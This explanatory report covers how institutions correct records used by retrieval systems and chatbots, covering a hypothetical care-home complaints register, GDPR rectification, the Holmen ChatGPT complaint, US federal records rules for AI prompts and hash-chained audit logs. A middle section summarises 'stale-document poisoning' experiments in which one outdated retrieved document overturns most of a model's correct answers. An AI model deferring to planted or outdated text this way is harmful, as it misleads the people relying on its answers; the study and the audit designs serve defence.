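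The evidence on whether people notice errors this way is mixed. Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, restated each query and highlighted the cells it had used. In their study with online workers, these explanations improved the correctness of the system's answers. But Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, tested three aids with 26 people: step-by-step explanations in plain language, diagrams of the query, and a chatbot that asked for feedback. None did much to help people find and fix errors faster or more accurately. The results may differ because Ning and colleagues used mistakes that stronger models had made on complex databases.

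*SQLucid* (2024) goes further and lets users edit the explanation of each step, which changes the query. The official could replace "received" with "decided" without knowing SQL, but she would still have to notice that the word was wrong. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) points out that checking lets users catch errors but does not make the model produce fewer of them.

The city could reduce the need for checking by telling the model that "upheld in 2025" refers to the date of the decision. BIRD supplies such notes with its questions, but models don't always follow them. One note defined "sodium-free" as containing no sodium, but the model's query accepted anything below 5. Thinking Machines traced 24.2% of the failures in a pilot analysis to ignored notes. It would be safer to have a trained colleague write the queries for the most common figures, so that the model only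 has to choose a query and fill in the home and the year.

For other questions, a restatement is still worth showing, since it takes almost no extra work and gives the official a chance to object. The city shouldn't count it as a check until it knows how often staff catch mistakes. To find out, the city could give staff a set of restatements, some from queries with a deliberately wrong date or home, and record which ones they approve.

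## Correcting a record after it has been indexed

Suppose that on 12 May 2026 an appeal panel overturns one of the 37 complaints about care home 112 that the invented city upheld in 2025. On 20 May, a clerk changes the outcome in the register from "upheld" to "overturned". The database's log keeps the old value and the time of the change.

An official who counted the upheld complaints on 15 May got 37. That matched the register but not the legal position, because the register did not yet reflect the panel's decision three days earlier. A database that stores both the date of a decision and the date it was entered in the register can show that she reported the register correctly.

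If the city also has a RAG system, the old outcome may survive in several other places.

| Place | What the city can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Change the entry and log the old value | Nothing misleading |
| Decision letter | Mark it as overturned and link it to the appeal decision | The letter itself, which the city should keep as evidence |
| Chunks and index | Delete the letter's chunks and index the marked version | Chunks of other documents that repeat the outcome, and backups |
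| Stored answers | Delete the answers that used the letter | Copies that staff have saved or sent |
| Documents that quote an answer | Correct its own and notify other holders | Copies the city doesn't know about |
| A model trained on the records | Block some answers, or train a new model on corrected records | The old record's influence, unless the city replaces the model |

### From the index to other people's documents

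*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to correct an index when a document changes. The software deletes every chunk that came from the document, splits the new version into chunks and computes new embeddings. It stores a version number and the time of indexing with each chunk, so a reviewer can later check which version the model received. This updates only the document that changed. If the city's annual report also lists the complaint as upheld, the report's chunks stay in the index because nobody has changed the report.

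Keeping old versions for auditors creates another risk. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that a system indexing everything in storage may retrieve superseded versions alongside current ones. The city should therefore keep old versions out of the index that staff normally search, and use them only for questions about a past date.

Some systems also store answers and reuse them to save money. *FinCacheServe* (2026) describes one for company documents that lists the answers that depended on each document. When a filing changes, the system uses the list to invalidate those answers. The city could use a similar list to decide whom to notify if it had also logged who received each answer.

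A list like this can miss an appeal, however. If the city files the panel's decision as a new document and leaves the original letter unmarked, the system will not invalidate anything, because the letter has not changed and no earlier answer can have depended on the new document. Somebody has to record that the decision overrides the letter.

Documents outside the system are the hardest to reach. Scientific publishing gives an idea of the scale. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) examines about 10.5 million biomedical papers, of which some 218,600 (2.1%) cited at least one paper that a journal had retracted by a set date. Journals later retracted only 683 (0.3%) of these citing papers. Most of the others probably didn't need retracting, because a paper may cite another in passing or to criticise it. Because journals publish their retractions and papers list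 their references, someone can at least identify the citing papers, but a council memo that repeats a figure from a chatbot may have no reference list.

### Experiments with outdated documents

If the city misses an old chunk, the model may well answer from it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. For example, routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks was once standard advice. They first asked each model a question without any documents. If it answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document that supported the old answer.

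The Llama and Qwen models abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct answers, and 66% and 75% when the prompt told them to follow the document. In a separate test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so their weakness was in telling whether a document still applied.

These experiments gave the model only the old document, whereas a search of the city's files might also find the appeal decision. But the city's position is worse in another way, because the models in the experiments could already answer correctly without the document, while a model reading about a private complaint would have no prior information to contradict the old letter. Many workplace systems also instruct the model to rely on the retrieved documents, and that kind of instruction increased the errors.

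Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates helped. For each of 50 reversals, they kept the old document the same and dated the question either when the advice was still valid or after it had lapsed. The dates alone changed the answers only a little. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The city should therefore add "overturned on appeal, 12 May 2026" to every chunk of the letter, since the date of the original decision would probably not be enough.

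Giving the model the current document along with the outdated one reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Given the current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.0% of the questions correctly and gave false or misleading answers to 4.3%. Adding one outdated passage lowered correct answers to 80.8% and raised false or misleading ones to 14.6%, although the prompt included dates and told the model to prefer the latest information. Putting the newest passages first raised correct answers to 88.0%, but the same order cut a smaller Qwen model's correct answers from 53.7% to 40.8%. These models date from 2024, so the direction of the results is more useful than the exact rates.

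Favouring recent documents in the search has a drawback too, because the search can miss the current document. When Ouyang and colleagues tried it, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with the current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. Ahmed and colleagues found that taking account of dates and signs that a document had been replaced reduced the errors from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate. Age is also a poor guide in an archive, because a 2019 decision that nobody has appealed is still valid.

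### Which version was in force

Similarity search has trouble with versions of a record partly because they are sometimes too alike. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a period from 30 days to 60. Both versions resemble a question about the period almost equally, so the scores don't show which one applies.

In other cases, the search misses the correction because its wording is too different from the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a programming library, is still unpatched. The search finds the notice that announced the flaw. The note announcing the repair says only that version 4.17.12 fixed it, and it ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents, so the system wrongly answers that the flaw is unpatched. An appeal decision that gives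 only a case number and the words "appeal allowed" could be just as hard to find.

de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that this makes similarity search unsuitable for establishing what the law was on a given date. His example is the question of whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added housing to Article 6 in 2000. A search may return today's text, which includes it, or several versions that share most of their words. Nothing in the similarity scores identifies the version in force in 1999.

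Amendments make this harder because they usually state only the new wording. To find the law as it stood on a past date, a system has to apply each change in order. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) shows the same difficulty with a building contract. A search for the grade of concrete in a station returns clauses from 2020, 2022 and 2024 because all of them match the question. A reader has to follow the deletions and replacements to work out that the station box needs Grade 40, while separate retaining walls may stay at Grade 30.

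de Martim's remedy is to store each provision as an entry with its own versions. Each version has the dates on which it was in force and a link to the amendment or ruling that started or ended it. The system stores the date of legal effect separately from the date of recording, as the city needs to do for its appeal. Software then retrieves the law through a fixed set of functions. One of them, statesAt(*r*, *T*, *c*), returns the versions of provision *r* that were valid on date *T* in legal context *c*, such as a particular jurisdiction or type of proceeding. For Article 6 in 1999, it would return the text without housing. If no version was in force, the system would report that instead of offering the nearest one.

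The language model would turn the question into calls to these functions and write up the results, but it would not choose the version. De Martim prefers this to letting a model write its own database queries, because a query can run without errors and still omit the condition that excludes repealed law. Using the wrong date column, as in the city's text-to-SQL example, is the same kind of mistake.

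A system that records dated amendments to a law would also have to record court rulings, because courts can change what a law means without changing its words. Between 1991 and 2019, Brazil's Supreme Court changed its position three times on whether someone could start serving a sentence before the final appeal, while the constitution's wording on the presumption of innocence stayed the same.

De Martim explains the problem convincingly but reports no test of the remedy. Legal experts would have to enter and check every amendment and ruling, which is expensive. Dated chunks would provide much of the benefit more cheaply, and the city could also use them to repeat an old search. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, answered 90% of questions on one test correctly, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

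Even after finding the right version, a model may leave out its status. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) includes a small test with building rules. On its two larger collections, the system correctly answered both questions about whether a provision was in force. But when asked about a rule for tall blocks, it presented a 2026 provision as current without mentioning that it had not yet taken effect. On the largest collection, it cited the booklet that contained the provision. The software could print the validity dates from the database next to each answer instead of relying on the model to state them.

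### The right to rectification

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a legal right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. Personal data is information about an identifiable living person. If a complaint about a care home identifies its manager, she has rights under the GDPR, but the company that runs the home does not.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires an organisation to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement. Under Article 19, the organisation must tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person concerned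 asks who the recipients are, the organisation must tell her.

The manager might not be able to make the city delete its first decision, because the city did uphold the complaint in 2025. But any statement that the decision still stands is inaccurate. Adding the result of the appeal corrects this and preserves the evidence, unlike removing the two withdrawn US court orders from their dockets.

Article 19 is the hardest of the three to apply to a chatbot's answers. If the city sent the decision letter to a regulator, its correspondence file names the recipient, but if an official pasted an answer about the manager into an email, the city may not know that it disclosed anything. An organisation that keeps poor logs could then benefit from the exception for impossible notifications by saying that it could not trace the recipients. A data protection authority might reject that excuse, but the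 manager would still not know who had read the error.

### The Holmen complaint

A well-known European dispute about accuracy concerns a model's output rather than an institution's files. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included correct details, including his home town and the number of his sons. On 20 March 2025, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority. noyb says that nobody has ever accused him of a crime (noyb, 2025).

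The Decoder, a news site, could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The full chat history is not public, so earlier prompts may have influenced the answer. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was switched off and that other accounts could produce the same answer, but it has not shared evidence for the second claim.

noyb's legal argument relies on Article 5(1)(d). It contends that OpenAI had to take every reasonable step to keep the personal data in ChatGPT's answers accurate, and that a warning about possible mistakes does not remove this duty. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it would stop producing such results. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of Holmen's data and suggested a fine. A heading in the complaint asks OpenAI to notify everyone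 who received the output, but the text below it does not explain how the company would find them.

Holmen had already contacted OpenAI and, according to noyb, received a standard reply. After the complaint, a spokesperson told Davies (*OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*, 2025) that the company was reviewing it, that it concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since improved the product's accuracy. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began to search the web, but objects that the false information may remain in the model. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had told noyb that it could not correct the data and could only block it in response to certain prompts.

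Web search can correct an answer without correcting the model. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that this usually works when the search finds a current document, but it doesn't help when the search is off or finds nothing useful. The fine-tuning that noyb requested might likewise suppress the false answer without erasing it, since, according to the group, nobody can be sure of complete erasure unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

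It is also unclear whether there was ever a false record to erase. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen and Per Meyerdierks explain that a hallucination is newly generated text, not a copy of an error in the training data. A better argument from noyb is that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, so a false answer could become training data for a later model. Jansen and Meyerdierks also ask whether an invented statement counts as personal data at all, and suggest that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's answer read like a biography and contained real details, so that test seems to favour Holmen.

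No authority has yet settled these questions. According to noyb's case log, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by 30 June 2025. Jansen reported that the commission was still handling the complaint in October 2026.

### Retrieval and training in the Virginia protocol

An institution can avoid part of Holmen's problem by not training models on its records. In *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol*, Lo (2026) proposes this as a default for archives, applying the conservation principle that archivists should not do what they cannot undo. The protocol permits retrieval systems that leave items under the archive's control. It prohibits training general-purpose models unless the archive can trace outputs to individual items and has an enforceable right to stop further use.

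Lo argues that once a model has learned from an item, it is usually impossible to isolate the item's influence, remove it on demand or verify that it has gone. Narrow models trained mainly on an archive's own collections are more acceptable because the archive can have them destroyed. Lo accepts that a company is unlikely to destroy a large commercial model for one archive. For those models, the archive would rely on its right to stop new training and have its items removed from search indexes.

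Models also often fail to connect a published correction with the original. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted, without letting them search the web. The models wrongly classified between 82% and 88% of the articles as not retracted.

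In *Memory Without Origin*, Lo (2026) calls retrieval and training "categorically different acts", because an archive can remove an item from a retrieval system. But retrieval also leaves copies in chunks, embeddings, caches, backups, logs and answers. Lo (2026) recognises this in the *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit*, where a standard condition for approving projects requires users to delete materials from backups, caches and logs only "where feasible".

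The toolkit also makes the boundary less clear by listing "embedding at scale" next to training among the uses that need explicit review. Read literally, this would cover most retrieval systems, since they rely on embeddings. But a form in the same toolkit refers to "embedding into model weights", so Lo may have meant only training. An archive that adopts the rules should specify whether they cover embeddings used for retrieval.

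In practice, the toolkit's test depends more on who controls the server than on technique. Reviewers must treat a request as training if the tool sends materials to an outside server the institution does not control, or if they don't know whether it does. A city that sent its chunks to a commercial model over the internet might therefore face the stricter review, even if the supplier promised not to train on them. This precaution is sensible because the city may have as little control over the supplier's copies as over a trained model.

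When an institution runs its own retrieval system, each chunk of a record is a separate index entry with an identification number, so staff can delete it and then search the index to confirm that it is gone. They can't do that with a record that a model was trained on. In both cases, the institution can't recall an answer that somebody has already copied into a memo.

To find those memos, the city would need to know who received the answers. Under the protocol, archives should log the query, the retrieved items and the answer where feasible, but record only the type of user, such as staff or researcher. That may suit a reading room, where researchers expect privacy. A city that followed the protocol could identify every logged answer that relied on the overturned complaint, but it would not know which officials to tell.

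## When US federal agencies must keep prompts and answers

An institution needs a log of prompts and answers to find everyone who relied on an error, but it may sometimes lawfully delete that log. For US federal agencies, whether deletion is lawful depends on the Federal Records Act, which requires them to document their work and forbids them to destroy records without approval. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record keeping, sent agencies a memorandum on how the act applies to AI, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Its rules are the same whether a model reads an agency's own files, searches the web or answers without consulting a source.

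### What makes a prompt a record

The U.S. Code's *Definition of records* sets two conditions for information to be a federal record. An agency must have made or received the information in connection with public business. The information must also be preserved by the agency, or be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the agency did or for the data it contains. A work question that an employee types into a chatbot meets the first condition but not necessarily the second. The National Archives therefore concludes that using AI does not "in and of itself" create a record.

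A prompt or answer can become a record through later use. The memo tells agencies to consider whether they used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into their systems or had control over it, and whether they have to keep it for business or legal reasons. It does not specify how many of these criteria an item must meet. An AI-written meeting summary is probably a record if the user circulates it, but probably not if she keeps it only to refresh her memory. A prompt is probably a record if it is saved in an agency system and somebody has circulated it or used it for more than personal convenience. An answer that nobody acts on is probably not a record.

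An agency has not necessarily "received" information that exists only on the servers of a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. But an employee who writes a prompt as part of her job has surely made it, and the agency may have to preserve the prompt even if no internal policy covers it.

Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* reported that uses of commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are probably not records. The National Archives memo makes that point only about the software itself. An employee's prompts to ChatGPT, and what she does with the answers, can still be records.

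Each agency first decides for itself whether something is a record, but the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, can make a determination that binds every agency. If an agency cannot clearly tell whether something is a record, the regulations in eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009) advise treating it as one. The memo refers agencies to the section that contains this guideline but doesn't repeat it.

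### A white paper and an investigation

The memo describes two scenarios. In the first, an employee asks an AI platform questions while exploring topics for a white paper. She has switched on a log of her questions and answers in case she needs them again. She then changes the focus of the paper and never shares the early answers, uses them or saves them in an agency system. Those answers are probably not records.

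In the second example, an agency logs everything its staff do on its AI platform. The security department suspects that an employee is misusing resources, so it captures the log of that person's activity over a set period and uses it to investigate. The agency's filing rules require the captured log to go into the case file, which makes it a record.

The National Archives calls both the user's log and the agency's log audit trails, although some products let users switch theirs off. Such a log is convenient for the user but of little help to a reviewer who suspects them of something. The agency's log in the second scenario is more useful, but the agency could probably have deleted it without anyone's approval before the security department captured it.

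That makes timing important. At West Midlands Police, the correct explanation of the false football match reached Parliament 80 days after the report. In England, the boy's lawyers received the prosecutor's invented citation more than five months after she wrote it down. In either case, an agency that routinely deleted logs after a month would have lost the relevant one before anyone knew to capture it.

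Neither scenario covers the most common case, in which an employee asks a question and uses the answer in her work.

### Transitory and intermediary records

An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule, a list approved by the National Archives that sets how long to keep each type of record. If an employee uses AI to write an email, the schedule for emails applies.

Agencies can destroy two types of records quickly, and the memo describes both in a sentence or two. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), which authorises the destruction, is stricter than the memo's description.

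| Type | The memo's description | What the schedule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Transitory record | An agency needs it for less than 180 days and not for financial or legal obligations. It can destroy the record when no longer needed. | The agency must not need it to start, support, evaluate or provide evidence of a decision. |
| Intermediary record | Someone used it to create a later record. The agency can destroy it once the later record exists. | It must exist only for that purpose, and the agency must not need it for legal or financial obligations or for a decision, as above. The agency must also wait until it has no further business use for the record. |

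The memo cites the schedule by item number, so a careful records officer will look up the full conditions, but a busy employee who reads only the memo could easily delete a prompt too early.

### The care-home figure

Suppose the register of care-home complaints belonged to a federal agency instead of a city. An official asks the retrieval system how many complaints about home 112 the agency upheld in 2025. She copies the answer, "ten", into a report and files it. The memo doesn't discuss a case like this, so the table is an interpretation of the rules, not the National Archives' stated position.

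| Item | If the report is routine | If the report supports a decision to close the home |
|---|---|---|
| Original complaint files | Keep under their own schedule | Keep under their own schedule |
| Filed report | Keep for as long as the schedule for such reports requires | Keep with the records of the decision |
| Prompt and answer | Probably intermediary records, which the agency can destroy when it no longer needs them | Keep as evidence of the decision |
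| Retrieved passages | Duplicate copies or intermediary records, which the agency can probably destroy | Keep as evidence of the decision |

The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) is the closest official guidance for the routine report. Its examples of intermediary records include queries run on electronic systems to create a later report. A question to a chatbot is similar enough that the official could probably delete it lawfully after filing the report.

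The agency might even argue that the prompt was a rough note, not a record, because she showed it to nobody. The regulations require it to keep working files such as rough notes if they were circulated for official purposes and contain unique information. But the memo describes exempt notes as ones that nobody circulated or relied on in a decision. If the report led to a decision, the official relied on the answer even though she kept the chat to herself.

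The retrieved passages are harder to classify, and the memo does not mention them. The statutory definition excludes duplicate copies that an agency keeps only for convenience, and the ten passages duplicate text from the complaint files. According to the National Archives' FAQ, however, a copy is a record if someone used it to make a decision or take action. Together, the passages also show that the model received text from only ten of the 37 complaints, which the complaint files don't show.

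If the report supports closing the home, destroying the prompt and passages would probably be unlawful. The agency could argue that the filed report is sufficient evidence of the decision, but this argument is weak because the report gives the number without showing how the official got it. The home's owner, or a judge, could not evaluate the decision properly without knowing that the search had stopped at ten. The regulations also require agencies to keep documentation that protects the rights of people directly affected by their actions.

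The official may not know in March that somebody will use her routine report in September to justify a closure. By then, the agency may have lawfully destroyed the evidence. She could prevent this by putting the prompt and a list of the retrieved complaints in an appendix, where they would be kept as long as the report.

### Searches for freedom-of-information requests

The memo gives one example of prompts that an agency may decide to keep. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask an agency for its records. If staff use AI to search for those records, the agency may require staff to save the prompts in the request's file, because the agency may later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration.

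Courts judge such a search by whether it was reasonable, so it can be adequate even if it missed a document. The agency must show "beyond material doubt" that it designed the search to find all relevant documents. It usually shows this with a declaration that describes the search terms and the type of search, and confirms that staff searched every file likely to contain relevant material.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, applied this test in *Roger Hall v. CIA* (2025), which the Justice Department lists as *Accuracy in Media v. CIA*. The case concerned American service members who went missing or became prisoners in the Vietnam War. A lower court had ordered the CIA to search its operational files for, among other things, 1,400 reports of live sightings. The agency found nothing. Its declaration gave "Vietnam", "missing in action" and "image" as examples of its search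 terms. The examples did not include "live sighting" or "Laos", although some of the alleged sightings were in Laos.

The CIA replied that it had listed only some of its search terms, but it never disclosed the rest. The court refused to assume a broader search "in an informational vacuum" and sent the case back, requiring the CIA to search again or explain its terms properly.

An AI prompt replaces those search terms, so an agency that deleted the prompt could end up in the CIA's position. The prompt alone may not be enough. A retrieval system may rewrite the question and pass only the top 20 chunks to the model, and a judge would need to know both facts to decide whether the search could have found everything relevant. An agency that said only "We asked the system for all records of live sightings" would give the judge less information than the CIA did with its incomplete list.

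### Requests for officials' chat logs

People have also used freedom-of-information laws to request the chats themselves. In the United States, FOIA covers "agency records", which courts interpret separately from the Federal Records Act's definition of records. The nearest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (2021), in which a nonprofit had requested about six months of senior officials' internet browsing histories from two agencies.

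The court held that the histories were not agency records. Both agencies let employees delete their histories, neither stored them centrally, and other staff had never read or relied on them. The judges noted that actual use is often decisive. They did not require the agencies to find out how the officials themselves had used their histories, and they rejected the argument that the agencies could have imposed stricter control. The memo cites no court cases, but its questions about use, control and integration closely resemble the court's.

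A chat log reveals more than a browsing history, which is an automatic list of pages visited, because it contains the official's own words and an answer she may have pasted into a decision. This gives a requester a reasonable argument that the agency relied on the chat. But the ruling gives agencies a bad incentive to let staff delete their chats, because an agency that does so can more easily claim that it doesn't control the chats.

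In January 2025, someone asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the complete ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The department refused in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) because the account contained both personal and official chats, and it estimated that separating them would exceed the £600 limit, equivalent to 24 hours of work. It suggested a narrower request for the plain text of the official chats alone.

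Someone made that request the same day, and the department released the chats a month later in the *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Kyle had asked seven questions, including which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. He also asked for explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. A US official who asked the same questions and did nothing with the answers could probably treat the chats as non-records, but the British department disclosed Kyle's because they related to its work. The released text has no dates and doesn't show whether Kyle used any of the answers.

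The memo does not apply to the US president, whose records fall under a separate law. Two senior House Democrats were pressing for records of President Trump's AI use, according to Dille (2026, *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*). Wilkinson (2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*) reported that they had asked for a closed-door briefing on topics including rules for keeping AI-related documents.

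### Broader rules in Washington State, the Army and Australia

Washington State defines public records more broadly than the federal government does. Its law covers any document that an agency makes or receives in connection with public business, whether or not it is worth preserving. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) concludes that prompts and answers about public business are records, even if an employee uses a personal account.

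King County, which includes Seattle, applies this to its own staff in *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026). How long staff must keep prompts and answers depends on their purpose. They must generally keep material used to develop a policy for six years, communications with the public about complaints for three, and internal reports for two. Prompts and answers used for brainstorming, drafting or editing have no minimum period. Washington State therefore also lets staff delete many chats, but the public can request any that still exist.

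The weak point is the county's software, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which deletes chats after 30 days under the county's settings. Staff have to recognise within that time that a chat is worth keeping, then copy each prompt and answer manually into another document. They can instead export the answer to Word, but this leaves out the prompt. An employee could easily copy only the parts that support her decision, and the guidance doesn't ask her to save any passages that Copilot retrieved.

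The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) assigns this work to the operators of AI systems rather than their users. Operators must capture every stage of an interaction, including the prompts, the outputs and any feedback. They must retain all user interactions as official records under one paragraph, but work out which parts qualify under another. The second instruction fits the later National Archives memo better, but capturing everything first preserves the evidence for deciding what qualifies. The guidance stays in force until the Army replaces or withdraws it, and the memo doesn't forbid agencies from keeping more than the minimum.

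The National Archives of Australia also defines records broadly. *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that Australian federal agencies create or receive as government records. The Archives expects agencies to destroy most prompts once they have no further use for them. But if an important record or decision relied on an AI answer, the agency may have to keep the answer, the prompt and the source material, linked together. If an agency can't capture evidence it has decided it needs, it may have to reconsider using AI for that task. This is a better rule for the care-home closure than anything in the US memo, because the agency would have to consider the evidence before it chose the tool.

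### Whether use is the right test

The National Archives has good reasons not to treat every prompt as a record, and one is volume. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports more than 3.4 million AI users across the government in May. Storage is probably not the main difficulty. If each user asked ten questions a day and each answer drew on 30 kilobytes of retrieved text, the total would be about one terabyte a day, which a government can afford to store. Sorting costs much more, as the British department found with a single minister's account. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) calls keeping everything "a strategy for chaos", even though the state defines a record very broadly.

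Privacy is another reason. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes thousands of pages of chats that cities in Washington State released to journalists. Employees had asked for help declining a birthday invitation, applying for other jobs and telling a colleague that their work was not good enough. Staff might stop asking candid questions if they expected strangers to read them.

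The memo is also consistent with how agencies treat paper. An official who writes a calculation on a notepad does not have to file it if she shows it to nobody and does not rely on it. It would be odd to impose a stricter duty because she typed the same calculation into a chatbot.

A chat's status depends on how somebody used it, but often only the chat itself shows that. The journalists in Washington State compared the logs with documents that cities had sent out. About half of the sentences in a letter from the mayor of Bellingham matched ChatGPT's draft fully or in part, and an aide to the mayor of Everett had generated an entire letter to a congressman from a three-sentence prompt. None of the documents the journalists reviewed disclosed the use of AI. A federal agency could probably have classed such prompts as intermediary records and destroyed them after sending the letters.

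The logs also showed staff checking ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT summarised 29 public comments on Everett's development plan as expressing significant concern about rapid growth. An employee who read the comments objected that most supported more housing. If nobody had objected, a wrong summary could have gone to the council, and a later reader of the plan could not have known that a model had written the summary.

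The person who had a chat often decides whether it was important. Kim Lund, the mayor of Bellingham, used ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so her chats were not saved. She considered them transitory and may well have been right, but nobody else can check. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they do not record their interactions with AI.

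Answers that lead an official to do nothing are especially easy to lose. Suppose she asks whether home 112 has had any serious complaints, the system misses them and answers no, and she doesn't send an inspector. She relied on the answer, so the chat should count as a record, but it produced no report or letter that would point anyone to it. To anyone else, it looks the same as the unused research in the memo's first scenario.

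An agency could address most of this by keeping all logs for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and strictly limiting who may read them. The memo allows this, because keeping a log does not by itself make it a record. The ruling on browsing histories suggests that an unread log might not be open to FOIA requests either, although the agency's control over it would count in the requester's favour. Staff's questions about birthday parties would normally stay private, but investigators could open the relevant part of the log when a complaint arrived.

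## What an audit trail for a language model has to record

An agency that keeps its chatbot logs for two years may still lack the records an investigator needs. A list of users and times would show that an official consulted the invented city's system on 3 March 2026, but not what she asked about care home 112 or which complaints the model received. If the same question later got a different answer, the investigator would also need to know who changed the index or the model, and who approved the change.

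### Linking changes to approvals

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a log that covers a system's whole life. For a company that trains its own model, the log begins with the sources and licences of the training data. A city that buys access to a model would begin with its choice of model and the supplier's restrictions on use. Later entries record how the model is adapted, evaluated, released to staff and operated day to day, including incidents and repairs.

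Small pieces of code called emitters write most of the entries, sending one to the log whenever, for example, a test finishes or an engineer changes the search settings. People write the rest. An *approval* records permission to go ahead, a *risk waiver* records an exception to a normal control, and an *attestation* records a statement that somebody vouches for, such as that the city may lawfully use the data. Each entry written by a person names whoever is responsible and gives the reasons, any limits on the decision and links to supporting documents.

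The entries share identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so a reviewer can put technical changes and human decisions in one sequence. The city's log might begin like this, using event names from the paper.

| Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | DatasetRegistered | Index 14, built from the complaints register |
| 28 February | Evaluation | Search found the right complaint for 188 of 200 test questions |
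| 2 March | Approval | Records manager allows index 14 for finding individual complaints, not for counting them |
| 2 March | DeploymentCompleted | Index 14 goes live for the licensing team |

On 3 March the official asked for a count. The software worked as configured, and only the approval shows that she used it for something the records manager had ruled out. A reviewer could then find out whether anyone had told her this use was ruled out. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that stricter versions of the log for risky uses could require approval before any release.

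Part of the model's history is in the supplier's own logs, which the supplier may not want to share. The paper proposes that the supplier publish a signed reference to an entry in its log, with a few harmless details such as the model version. The city could then check that its model matches the entry without seeing the training data. Nothing obliges a supplier to do this, so the city should require it in the contract.

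### How a chain of hashes exposes tampering

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. Suppose the city closes the home, the owner sues, and an administrator changes the logged answer from 10 to 37 so that the official appears to have misread a correct answer.

The design guards against this with hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and it changes if the text does. Each entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous entry's hash, which links the entries in a chain.

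A made-up rule, simple enough to work out on paper, shows the principle. The rule multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the numbers in the new entry and keeps the last three digits as the new hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so its calculation uses 0 instead.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash if 10 becomes 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March: manager approves index 14 | 0 × 7 + 2 + 14 = 16 | 16 |
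| 3 March: system answers 10 | 16 × 7 + 3 + 10 = 125 | 16 × 7 + 3 + 37 = 152 |
| 4 March: official files report 226 | 125 × 7 + 4 + 226 = 1,105, so 105 | 152 × 7 + 4 + 226 = 1,294, so 294 |

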